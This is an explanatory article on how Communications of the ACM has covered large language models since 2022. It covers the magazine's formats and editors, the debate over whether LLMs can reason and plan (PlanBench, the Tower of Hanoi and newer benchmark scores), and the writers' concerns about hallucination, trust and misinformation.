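# Communications of the ACM on large language models and generative AI since 2022

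## What is Communications of the ACM, and who writes in it about generative AI?

Communications of the ACM (CACM), first published in 1958, is the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main learned society for computing. When ACM (2024) relaunched it as a free, web-first publication, the society placed it somewhere between a popular science magazine, a technical resource for industry and a scientific journal. That mixture matters when citing the magazine on AI, because reviewed research articles, journalists' features and bloggers' polemics all appear under the same name.

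The magazine's core readers are ACM's members. All of them receive it, according to *The Blue Diamond* (2025), ACM's newsletter about its publications. In *New role*, Crick (2026), ACM's newly elected secretary and treasurer, gave the membership as 103,009, with more than half outside the United States. For almost 65 years, hardly anyone else could read the magazine without a personal or institutional subscription. Communications of the ACM opened its whole archive to everyone when it relaunched in early 2024. Much of the first year of printed argument about ChatGPT therefore reached only members and subscribers at first. Since the relaunch, the magazine has published everything online first and considered it for the printed issue afterwards, so the same piece can have two dates some months apart.

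James Larus, a professor emeritus at EPFL in Lausanne, has edited the magazine for nearly all of this period. He took over on 1 July 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. His predecessor, Andrew Chien of the University of Chicago, had held the post since July 2017, as the trade news service Knowledgespeak reported at the time. *Journals and Magazines EiCs*, ACM's list of editors, lists Larus as editor from 2022 to 2026. It ends Chien's tenure at 2020, which looks like the end of a first term. Larus still headed the masthead in the July issue of Communications of the ACM (2026).

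In that issue Larus criticized ACM itself in his editorial. He wrote that the society rarely takes positions on important topics, and that he had not seen its name in the furious recent debates about the future of AI. He also argued that it had become more a publisher than a professional society, since in 2024 membership dues brought in 6% of its $25.2 million revenue and its Digital Library brought in 77%. *Wither/Whither the ACM* (2026), a post on a computer science blog, largely agreed with him and added that AI was now forcing the field to rethink how it does research, publishes and teaches. Because ACM so rarely takes positions, the magazine's articles about language models give the opinions of the people who signed them and seldom reflect an official ACM view.

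### How a piece gets into the magazine

An editorial board under the editor-in-chief oversees selection, but the process varies a good deal by format. The table is based on Communications of the ACM's *Author Guidelines*.

| Format | Who writes | Who chooses | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion pieces | Anyone may submit, up to five pages and ten references | Editorial board and editor-in-chief | Yes |
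| Regular columns | Standing columnists | Editorial board; no separate procedure published | Not stated |
| News features | Staff and freelance journalists | News editors, from pitches and tips | Not stated |
| Research articles | Anyone may submit, up to ten pages and forty references | Editorial board and editor-in-chief | Yes |
| BLOG@CACM | Bloggers who volunteer or whom readers recommend | The magazine; no selection procedure published | Not stated |

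Peer review means less for an opinion piece than for a research article. Reviewers can check the facts and reasoning, and the guidelines ask for carefully reasoned pieces, but nobody can verify a forecast about the job market in 2030. The editors also want disagreement. An incoming chair of the opinion section, then called Viewpoints, wrote in Communications of the ACM of hoping to "stir some vigorous debate".

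The columns appear in the opinion section, where several of the best-known commentators on AI write. Peter Denning of the Naval Postgraduate School has a column on the profession of computing. Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, has written a column for years, and so has Moshe Vardi, a senior editor and former editor-in-chief. These writers have regular slots, unlike contributors who submit a single essay for a board's approval.

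Professional science and technology writers, including Logan Kugler, Esther Shein and Samuel Greengard, write the news features, which run to at most 2,000 words. The news section does not accept guest posts or promotional material. The features mostly report what researchers told the writer, so the reliability of their claims depends on the people interviewed.

Two other sections, Practice and Research Highlights, matter less here. Practice publishes articles for working programmers, and Communications of the ACM promises that the section's board and outside reviewers will review them. Research Highlights reprints shortened versions of strong papers. ACM's special interest groups or a board member nominate papers, and the board chooses among them. Nobody may nominate their own work.

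BLOG@CACM is the loosest format, and much of the sharpest writing on AI appeared there. It takes first-person posts on a wide range of subjects, including AI agents in healthcare, whether LLMs help or hinder developers, and vibe coding (making software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code largely unread) in programming classes. Some posts also appear later in the printed magazine under the BLOG@CACM label.

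Citations to Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, need the most care. His author archive at Communications of the ACM includes posts on GPT-4, on AI regulation and on whether generative AI might turn out to be a dud. The magazine's blog republished many of them from his own newsletter, so a citation to Communications of the ACM can refer to a post that no referee saw. Such a post may still be right, but publication in the magazine is weaker evidence of that than it would be for a research article.

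In the current guidelines, the editors warn authors that "the 100th article on ChatGPT faces a very high bar", so they had evidently received many submissions on the subject.

### What the writers are arguing about

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold a hundred thousand or more. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. A page of prose takes several hundred of these steps.

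Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The network might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.05, with the rest spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. (The figures are invented for illustration.) The software may always take the likeliest token, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is why the same question can get different answers. The probability of a whole text is the product of the separate steps:

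p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In the first and largest stage of training, developers show the network real text and adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. In the example, the penalty is about 0.1 if the real text continues with "Canberra" and about 3 if it continues with "Sydney". Over trillions of tokens, the network learns a great deal of grammar, fact and style, since all of them help with the prediction.

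It also explains hallucinations, the false or invented statements that a model presents as fact, which the magazine covers often. The penalty measures how well the network predicts text and contains no separate term for truth. If a user asks about an obscure person's birthplace, the most likely continuation still has the form of a birthplace, whether or not the training text contained the answer. Later training can teach a model to respond that it doesn't know, and a search tool can supply the missing fact, but neither has eliminated the problem. The magazine's journalists also treated it as an open question whether engineers will fix hallucinations or they are inherent in the method, as in the article headlined "LLM Hallucinations: A Bug or A Feature?"

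OpenAI had built GPT-3 in 2020 and was already selling developers access to it when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT differed partly in its training. People had written examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts, and OpenAI had used the rankings to train it to give answers people prefer. As a result, it responded to a request where an older model might have continued the text. It was also free to use, through a text box on a web page. Millions of people tried it within weeks, many of them students and programmers. BLOG@CACM soon ran a post on what ChatGPT and automatic program generation meant for the future of software, and another called "Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things". Both appear in an archive list at Communications of the ACM.

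The second large change came later, and readers of the early pieces can easily miss it. A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Researchers at Google reported in 2022 that models solved more arithmetic word problems when the prompt included worked examples with the steps written out. This works because, in the loop described above, each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A model that has written "12 boxes of 8 is 96" can then use the 96, instead of having to produce the final answer without any written steps.

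A reasoning model is an LLM with further training to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first that many people used. In a common form of this training, the model makes many attempts at problems that a program can check, such as mathematics with a known answer or code with tests, and the developers make the steps in successful attempts more likely. Such models often try an approach, find an error and start again. They still produce text one token at a time, and they cost more to run because a hard question may take thousands of tokens before the answer begins.

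So the date of a piece matters. When Marcus and the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati questioned in 2023 posts whether LLMs can reason, they were writing about models that had no such training.

### The coverage from 2022 to 2026

The list below covers prominent pieces, not everything the magazine printed. Dates are those of the printed issue where there is one. The 2025 dates come from two bibliographic databases, dblp's *Communications of the ACM, Volume 68* and researchr's *Journal*, and from a course reading list, UCSB CS156's *AI*. The February and April 2026 entries are cover titles from Communications of the ACM (2026).

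- July 2022: Hang Li, "Language Models: Past, Present, and Future", research article.
- Winter 2022–23: Bertrand Meyer, on ChatGPT, automatic program generation and the future of software, blog post.
- January 2023: Matt Welsh, "The End of Programming", opinion.
- Spring 2023: Gary Marcus, "GPT-4's Successes, and GPT-4's Failures", blog post.
- June 2023: Peter Denning, "Can Generative AI Bots Be Trusted?", column.
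- August 2023: Vinton Cerf, "Large Language Models", column.
- August 2023: Gary Marcus, "What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?", blog post.
- September 2023: Peter Denning, "The Smallness of Large Language Models", column.
- September 2023: Subbarao Kambhampati, "Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?", blog post.
- February 2024: Paul Denny and colleagues, "Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI", research article.
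- 2024: "LLM Hallucinations: A Bug or A Feature?", news.
- January 2025: Logan Kugler, "Who Owns AI's Output?", news.
- April 2025: Logan Kugler, "How Do You Measure AI?", news.
- April 2025: George Neville-Neil, "The Drunken Plagiarists", column.
- June 2025: Peter Denning, "In Large Language Models We Trust?", column.
- 2025: Samuel Greengard, "Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations", news.
- February 2026: "Against Imaginary Friends", on digital companions.
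- February 2026: "From Model Training to Model Raising".
- April 2026: "Communication Bias in Large Language Models".
- July 2026: Esther Shein, "Protecting Higher Education in the Age of AI", news.
- July 2026: Moshe Vardi, "Whither Computing?", column.
- July 2026: Carlos Baquero, "When Science Goes Agentic", blog post in print.
- July 2026: Paulo Garcia, "I, (Language Emulation of) Robot", opinion.
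- July 2026: Zhicheng Lin, "Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review", opinion.

A word index gives a rough check on how the vocabulary changed. University of Utah's *Index file section L for cacm2020.bib*, which in this version covers issues from 2020 to March 2026, first lists the word "LLMs" in February 2024. It lists the word in seven items that year, three in 2025 and five in the first three issues of 2026. The index matches exact words, so it misses pieces that spell the term out, such as Cerf's column of August 2023, and the dip in 2025 may mean little. The pattern is clearer for "agentic", the usual adjective for AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with some independence. University of Utah's *Index file section A for cacm2020.bib*, which runs to November 2026, lists it in six items, all from 2026.

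## Can large language models reason and plan?

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, thought that large language models could not reason or plan. In September 2023 Communications of the ACM ran his post "Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?" on its blog. He claimed that LLMs fail at planning problems that any standard planning program can solve. He also claimed that a model could get such problems right without reasoning, by producing an answer that resembles something in its training text, which he called approximate retrieval. Test scores can settle the first claim, and by 2026 they had mostly contradicted it. The second is harder to settle because it depends on how a model reaches its answers and on what counts as reasoning.

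Kambhampati also objected to how the field collected its evidence. In June 2022 he wrote a post titled "AI as (an Ersatz) Natural Science?", and he repeated the phrase in 2023. He complained that researchers were observing what these huge systems could do, much as a biologist observes an organism, and inferring abilities from what they saw. But a correct answer looks the same whether the model worked it out or remembered it, so his group wanted a test that could distinguish the two.

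### Blocks World, with and without the familiar words

Planning, in this sense, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal, with each action allowed when it is taken. In Blocks World, a standard planning exercise, a single hand moves blocks around a table. It can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It holds one block at a time and cannot move a block that has another on top.

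Suppose that C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough. The third column gives the same plan in the disguised wording that *PlanBench* (2022), by Valmeekam, Olmo, Kambhampati and colleagues, includes in its test problems.

| Step | Ordinary wording | Disguised wording | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A | Hand holds C |
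| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C | All three on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C | B on C, A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A | Hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B | A on B on C |

The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C, and they interfere with each other. A planner that starts with A on B takes C off A and puts A on B, but then B cannot go onto C until A comes off again. A planner that starts with B on C can do it in two moves, but C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a pile of three. The plan that works takes C off A, puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

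In the disguised version, the prompt states the rules in full but with meaningless labels. "Attack", for instance, requires that the object has "province" (the block is clear) and "planet" (it is on the table) and that there is "harmony" (the hand is empty). Afterwards all three are false and the object has "pain" (it is in the hand). The new labels don't affect a planning program, because it searches over the rules without using the English meanings. A model that relies on the many descriptions of stacking in its training text loses that support. The gap between a model's scores on the two versions is therefore a rough measure of how much the familiar words were helping.

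Familiar words in the problems helped GPT-4 a great deal. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave it 600 problems with three to five blocks each and checked every plan with a program. GPT-4 solved 210 without a worked example in the prompt and 206 with one, or about 35% (Kambhampati's post has 30%). When misleading words replaced the familiar ones, it solved 1 problem without an example and 26 with one. When random strings replaced them, it solved none without an example and 12 with one. The random strings are a useful check because misleading words like "feast" might themselves confuse a model.

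The same team gave 50 people one problem each, in the ordinary wording, and 39 (78%) found a valid plan. The team did not report how people did on the disguised version, which many would presumably also find much harder.

Kambhampati's reasons for distrusting ordinary scores also apply to exams written for people. He wrote that when an interviewer first asked why manhole covers are round, the answer may have shown something about the candidate's analytical skill. Now it mostly shows whether the candidate has studied the question bank. Students can also practise on old exam papers, but their time is limited, while a model can train on almost all of them. An exam mark is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person, unless the examiners can show that the questions are new in more than their wording.

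### Three kinds of help, and LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati then considered whether some assistance might turn a poor planner into a real one. He objected to three kinds.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of the task. In his view, this only turns planning into retrieval from memory, so a higher score would not be evidence of planning. He added that his group's limited experiments had shown no significant improvement. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which Valmeekam and colleagues report a large gain, though the score was still poor. After they fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 solved problems, it solved 122 of the 600 test problems (20%), compared with 6 without fine-tuning.

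Kambhampati objected to human prompting because of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. A person who knows the answer and keeps telling the model to try again is doing part of the work, because the person decides when to stop. In a 2023 post he called this "chain of thought prompting", a term most researchers use for prompting in which nobody steers the model. He dropped the label but kept the objection in a revised version of the post, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024). The objection is sound for the kind of prompting he described.

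The third kind of help is self-critique, where the model checks its own plan and tries again. Many researchers expected this to work because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Kambhampati replied that this difference matters only for a system that actually computes the answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, later described tests in which GPT-4 tried to color the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same color. Self-critique made the results worse, because GPT-4 failed to recognize correct colorings and moved on to wrong ones. The evidence from Blocks World is slightly less negative. In PlanBench, GPT-4 judged 352 of 600 plans correctly, compared with the 206 it could produce. Some of those 352 correct judgments may be luck, since a model that approves every plan will be right about the valid ones.

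An outside checker did help. Valmeekam and colleagues connected GPT-4 to VAL, a program that tests each plan and identifies the faulty step, and gave it 50 Blocks World problems it had previously failed. Within 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 41 of them, taking fewer than four rounds on average. It also solved 35 of 50 delivery problems with trucks and planes, but only 5 of 50 problems in the disguised Blocks World.

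Kambhampati's positive proposal, LLM-Modulo, builds on this arrangement. The LLM suggests a plan, and a set of critics, each a separate program or occasionally a person, checks it for different faults. The LLM revises the plan in response to their criticisms until every critic accepts it. If the critics are reliable, no invalid plan gets through, but the system can still miss a valid plan if the LLM never proposes it. Writing the critics is easy for Blocks World but hard for planning a wedding, a difficulty Kambhampati and colleagues partly acknowledged when they noted that a verifier can take substantial work.

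### The Tower of Hanoi

In "The Illusion of Thinking" (2025), Apple researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. Marcus called the results "pretty devastating" in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, a newsletter post that BLOG@CACM republished.

Marcus's main example was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Anthropic's Claude solved the puzzle with seven discs less than 80% of the time and almost never solved it with eight. OpenAI's o3-mini did no better. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told Marcus that giving the models the solution algorithm, so that they only had to follow it, had not helped. The Apple team also reported that the models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, up to a point, and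 then shorter ones, although they had room to continue.

One reply concerns the length of the answer. To move n discs, one moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the n − 1 back on top. Each extra disc therefore doubles the work and adds one move, which comes to 2ⁿ − 1 moves in all. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and the errors are independent, its chance of a perfect solution is p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. At 99.9% accuracy per move, that gives:

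| Discs | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |

So a model can have the right algorithm and still fail most of the long puzzles through rare slips, which means a low score at ten discs doesn't show that it lacks the algorithm. But rare slips don't explain the results Marcus described. A score of 80% at seven discs implies about 99.8% accuracy per move, and at that rate the model should still solve eight discs about 64% of the time, yet the reported score was close to zero. Something else must have changed between seven discs and eight, and the shortening chains of thought suggest that the models were no longer writing out the whole solution.

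Marcus himself raised another objection, that many people also fail at eight discs. He answered that we invented computers to be reliable where people are not, and that he had no interest in an artificial general intelligence that makes our arithmetic mistakes. That is a fair demand of a product, but in making it he concedes that failing at eight discs does not show an absence of reasoning, unless the people who fail lack it too.

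Marcus accepted that the models can sometimes write a program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs, but said that even this was unreliable. In the comments under his post, one reader reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had given a correct solution and code for eight discs, and another reported getting a nine-disc solution and an animation, but only at off-peak times. Single successes are weak evidence of reliability, and the models may have solved the puzzle by running code. Still, writing the general program is arguably better evidence of understanding the puzzle than listing the 255 moves for eight discs without a mistake.

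OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck has since dismissed the Apple results more bluntly, calling them "wrong". In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he attributed them to a training quirk in models now obsolete and said that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. OpenAI sells those models, and he offered no new scores, though he said it would be interesting to run the tests again.

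### What newer models score

Kambhampati's group was among the first to test a reasoning model on planning. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 did far better on PlanBench than any earlier model but still fell far short of a perfect score. That gap has mostly closed since. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench sets, two of them disguised, without any outside planner. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but it scored 100% on three of the four sets when used within the paper's planning system.

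PlanBench problems are small, with at most five blocks and sixteen steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new ones across eight domains, including Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks. They allowed the models no tools and checked every plan with VAL. For the disguised version they replaced all the names with random strings. These are the numbers solved, as given in the paper's current version:

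| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

The claim that LLMs cannot plan is out of date as a general statement, though it fairly described the models Kambhampati tested in 2023.

The renaming result is more interesting because renaming was his own test for retrieval. GPT-4.1 solved no problems after the renaming, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14 out of 245. But Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's chains of thought and found that it often recognized a disguised domain from its structure, such as a grid with boxes to push. This happened in four of the eight domains, so memory may have helped there. In the other four it never recognized the domain, and its score fell by only 4, 1, 1 and 1 problems.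 For Blocks World it often used the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and building up from the bottom, as the six-action plan above does.

LLMs need large clusters of specialized chips to plan, while a classical planner typically needs seconds on one processor core. Disguised problems take even more computation. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), a smaller model, QwQ-32B, typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a disguised Blocks World problem, far more than for an ordinary one. The LLMs' performance is also uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while an older planner solved 34. LLM plans are not guaranteed to be valid either, so Corrêa and colleagues still had to check every one, which is consistent with Kambhampati's views.

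*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller, open models of up to 27 billion parameters on eight planning skills. Increasing model size and using longer chains of thought improved the models' judgments of whether an action is allowed and what it changes. Neither helped much with questions about the whole space of possibilities, such as whether any sequence of actions can reach a given state, or which facts must become true in every successful plan. An average score across the skills would have hidden this weakness. The study did not include the largest commercial models, so larger models might still overcome it.

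### Whether success would count as reasoning

Kambhampati maintains the second claim. He told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that "we are in wondrous times", but that reasoning models still work by approximate retrieval. He now places this between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. His recent research is about the chain of thought, which he prefers to call intermediate tokens and compares to mumbling to oneself to jog the memory. The words only have to make the right answer more likely to come next, whether or not they describe any reasoning.

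There is decent evidence that the words in a chain of thought can mislead. In 2025 his lab replaced the correct chains for a formal reasoning task with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse. Models trained only on correct chains sometimes wrote invalid ones and still reached the right answer. Researchers at New York University had found in 2024 that rows of dots could replace a readable chain. Another group, at Northeastern and Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

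By August 2025 the journalist Emma Stamm had written an article for *Communications* on models that show their steps, probably the one headlined "Scrutinizing LLM Reasoning Models". She said in Study Hall's *Emma Stamm Reported On What "Reasoning" Means In The Context of AI* (2025) that she had pitched a critique of the whole idea of artificial reason, and that her editor had suggested something less interpretive.

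These experiments are a good reason not to treat a chain of thought as a record of how the model got its answer, but they are weaker evidence that no reasoning took place. If dots work as well as words, the useful computation happens inside the network and isn't visible in the text. That computation could be retrieval or something closer to inference. Huang and colleagues found a hint of such hidden knowledge when they trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time, while the models' stated judgments were right 50% of the time.

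Mathematics is the hardest case for the retrieval view. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. There was no written solution for the model to retrieve. Bubeck said it solved the problem in its chain of thought, without Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Kambhampati explains such successes by saying that training on checked proofs and code teaches a model to stitch plausible steps together. That may well be how it works. But if stitching known steps together can settle an open problem, approximate retrieval now covers much of what people ordinarily mean by reasoning, and it predicts much less than it did in 2023, when it predicted that models would fail if the names in a problem changed.

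Other results support his warning that a high score on a reasoning test can mislead. Quanta Magazine described work by Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who found that reasoning models had scored very well on visual analogy puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts.

Murray Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models*, a research article in the magazine's February 2024 issue, had addressed the choice of words. An LLM asked which country lies south of Rwanda may well answer "Burundi", but he argued that it does not know this as a person does, because it cannot check its words against the world. He thought everyday shorthand is harmless when nobody takes it literally, as when we say that a watch doesn't realize the clocks have changed. But people do take it literally with LLMs, especially when a model improves because it was told to think step by step. They then expect human abilities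 the model may not have.

Shanahan thought that talk of belief becomes more reasonable as developers connect a model to tools, cameras or robots that let it test what it produces. He also denied that there must be some deep fact about whether a system "really" has a belief. For him, the question is whether we still want to use the word once we learn more about how the system works. On that approach, the second claim stays open until researchers understand these models much better. Users don't need an answer when a program like VAL can check the result, but Mitchell worries about cases where nobody can check it and people have to trust the way the model got there.

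## What dangers did the magazine's writers warn about?

No program can check a biography the way VAL can check a plan. In his August 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, Vinton Cerf reported that he had asked a chatbot for a 700-word obituary of himself, and that much of what it wrote about his life and work was false. Cerf could correct the errors himself, and they did little harm. But he had told a conference in February 2023 that advice with medical consequences is a more serious matter than a poor piece of fiction, as Fortune (2023) reported.

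Two years later, Cerf was more positive. His June 2025 column, *Revenge of the Bots*, recalls his earlier comments on hallucination and then calls the tools "increasingly useful and reliable". He wrote that sentence himself but used Google's Gemini to help write most of the rest, marking where the assisted part began. According to that part, retrieval from outside sources brings improvements of 42% to 68%, and step-by-step prompting raises accuracy by up to 35%. It cites no source for either figure and doesn't explain what the first one measures. The column is therefore evidence of little more than that an experienced user found the tools better. In January 2025, when he was a Google vice president, Cerf (2025) wrote that these systems produce counter-factual output even after training on factual material. The two statements are compatible, since a tool can improve and still produce false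 output.

### Why models invent things, and what helps

Samuel Greengard's news feature *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations* (2025) gives two main causes of hallucinations. Training rewards likely text whether or not it is true, which is why Anima Anandkumar of Caltech called hallucinations "a feature rather than a bug". Some of the training text is also wrong, so a model can mislead even when it faithfully reproduces what it learned, as Daphne Ippolito of Carnegie Mellon pointed out. Greengard also blamed the models' size and wrote that nobody disputes this, but he then reported that larger models trained on better data are generally more accurate.

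The best-known remedy for hallucination is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the web or a database and adds what it finds to the prompt before the model answers. This helps most with facts that change, such as who governs a state, but it can introduce errors when the search finds unreliable text. One of Greengard's examples of hallucination, the advice to put glue on pizza, came from a Google search summary that had apparently picked up an old joke from Reddit.

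Researchers at Oxford tried to detect hallucinations instead. Their method, semantic entropy, puts the same question to a model several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how widely they spread:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. If a model is asked ten times where someone was born and always answers Paris, in whatever words, H is 0. If it answers Paris five times, Lyon three times and Lille twice, H is about 1.03, which suggests that it is guessing. Greengard reported that the method found 45 errors among 150 claims in generated biographies. He didn't report how many errors it missed or how many true claims it flagged. Sebastian Farquhar, one of its inventors, told him that it doesn't work when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. It therefore can't catch falsehoods that the model has learned thoroughly.

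Anandkumar's own remedies are narrower. She trains some models on physical laws as well as data, and her toolkit LeanDojo uses a proof checker to verify each step a model proposes in a mathematical proof. She claimed 100% accuracy for it, which presumably means that the proofs it accepts are valid, not that it can prove everything. Proof checking wouldn't have helped with Cerf's obituary. Ippolito doubted that anyone should want to remove every hallucination, because hallucinations can help people looking for ideas in art, music or design.

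### Denning's case against trusting LLMs

Peter Denning's *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, published in the same issue as Cerf's praise, concluded that LLMs are not trustworthy. Denning began with trust between people. We trust someone, he wrote, if we think they have the skill to do what they promised, sincerely intend to do it, and care enough about the relationship to deal with us fairly when something goes wrong.

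Engineers can test a machine's competence against its specification. Its sincerity depends on whether its builders kept their word and were open about how they made it. Machines have no equivalent of care, so Denning thinks we should use them as we would deal with an unfamiliar online merchant, one transaction at a time. He accepts that they can be very useful on those terms. Lack of care is no special objection to LLMs, because an elevator doesn't care about its passengers either, so his argument rests mainly on competence.

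Denning compares LLMs with computer chips. A manufacturer runs a chip at increasing clock speeds, records the errors, and tells customers how fast they can safely run it. Denning wrote that nobody had found such a safe operating range for LLMs, and that no restriction on prompts seemed likely to guarantee a true answer. His claim about guarantees still seems right. He also passed on a rougher guide from a colleague in Oslo, who sorts tasks by type. For example, Denning might trust an LLM to summarize a book, but not to transcribe his session with a doctor.

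He expected that testers could at best estimate how likely each model was to hallucinate, and wrote that early experiments had sometimes brought the rate down to about 15%. He gave no source, and the figure is hard to use without one because a hallucination rate depends heavily on the questions and on what the tester divides by. In September 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short, deliberately difficult factual questions. The last two rows can be calculated from the first three.

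| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

Any of the last four rows except "declined" could be called a "hallucination rate", so the newer model's rate could be 26%, 54% or 33% on the same answers. None of these figures contradicts Denning's 15%, which may come from an easier task, such as summarizing a supplied document. Because definitions and tasks can differ, a rate above or below 15% for newer models doesn't by itself show that models have become worse or better since he wrote.

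The table also bears on his claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The two models got about equally many answers right, but one guessed far more often. Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), attributed such guessing partly to how developers score tests. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can only raise the score. They proposed a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that a model with probability p of being right gains on average by answering only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose an average of 0.6 points by guessing. This scoring wouldn't give a model knowledge it lacks, and a model could still be confident and wrong. But a model can decline to answer, so false answers are inevitable only if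 developers want it to answer nearly everything.

Denning argued that an LLM's structure amplifies errors because the model takes its own output back in as input. This can happen, as the arithmetic for the Tower of Hanoi showed. But reasoning models use the same loop to notice a mistake and go back, so the loop alone doesn't determine whether errors grow.

### What the approximation theorem guarantees

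Denning was more hopeful about plain neural networks for scientific work. He relied on what he called a uniform approximation theorem, more often known as the universal approximation theorem. In its usual form, take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error ε greater than 0. Then there is a network g such that

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the region.

Denning also wrote that when developers train a network on a large sample from such a function, its error stays within some bound E on every input in the region, including inputs outside the training set, and that E shrinks as the network and the sample grow. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it guarantees that a good network exists but not that training will find it.

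Marcus described a simple failure of this kind to the magazine's interviewer, Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*. In 1998 he trained small networks to return whatever number he gave them, using only even numbers written in binary. They handled some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never been trained to end an answer in 1. Denning could fairly reply that a sample without odd numbers is a bad sample, but then the guarantee comes from the sample and not from the theorem.

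A real bound needs stronger assumptions. Suppose the network matches its training examples exactly, every possible input lies within a distance δ of some example, and neither f nor g changes by more than L per unit of distance. Each can then change by at most Lδ between the example and the new input, so the error is at most 2Lδ. Making δ small is difficult when there are many variables. Ten examples can cover one variable at intervals of a tenth of its range, but a grid with the same spacing for ten variables needs ten billion examples.

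The theorem also doesn't separate scientific networks from LLMs, as Denning wanted it to. He argued that language is not a continuous function. But an LLM with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length can receive only finitely many prompts, and a continuous function can fit any finite set of points. So the theorem implies that some network gives very nearly the best possible answer to every prompt. Nobody knows how to find that network, so knowing that it exists gives little reassurance. Scientists have better reason to trust a network when they have tested it on new data from the conditions in which they plan to use it.

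Finally, Denning argued that users can't easily check an LLM, because the usual sources on the internet are already in its training data. This is only partly right, since training doesn't alter the original documents. Users can still check an answer against them, just as a person who has read a book can open it again to check a quotation. Checking fails when a document itself is wrong, or when another LLM wrote it.

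### Misinformation and the loss of trust

In an early 2023 post for Communications of the ACM, Marcus worried that fake websites would swamp the web. He described a ring of sites claiming that the television host Mayim Bialek sold CBD gummies. She had publicly denied it in March 2022, but many of the sites were still up eleven months later. They earned money from advertisements and scams. They also linked to one another, and because search engines treat links as a sign of importance, a large enough ring can make worthless sites look respectable. Paid writers used to produce this material, but Marcus argued that LLMs would make it so cheap that fake sites might become the biggest threat Google had ever faced.

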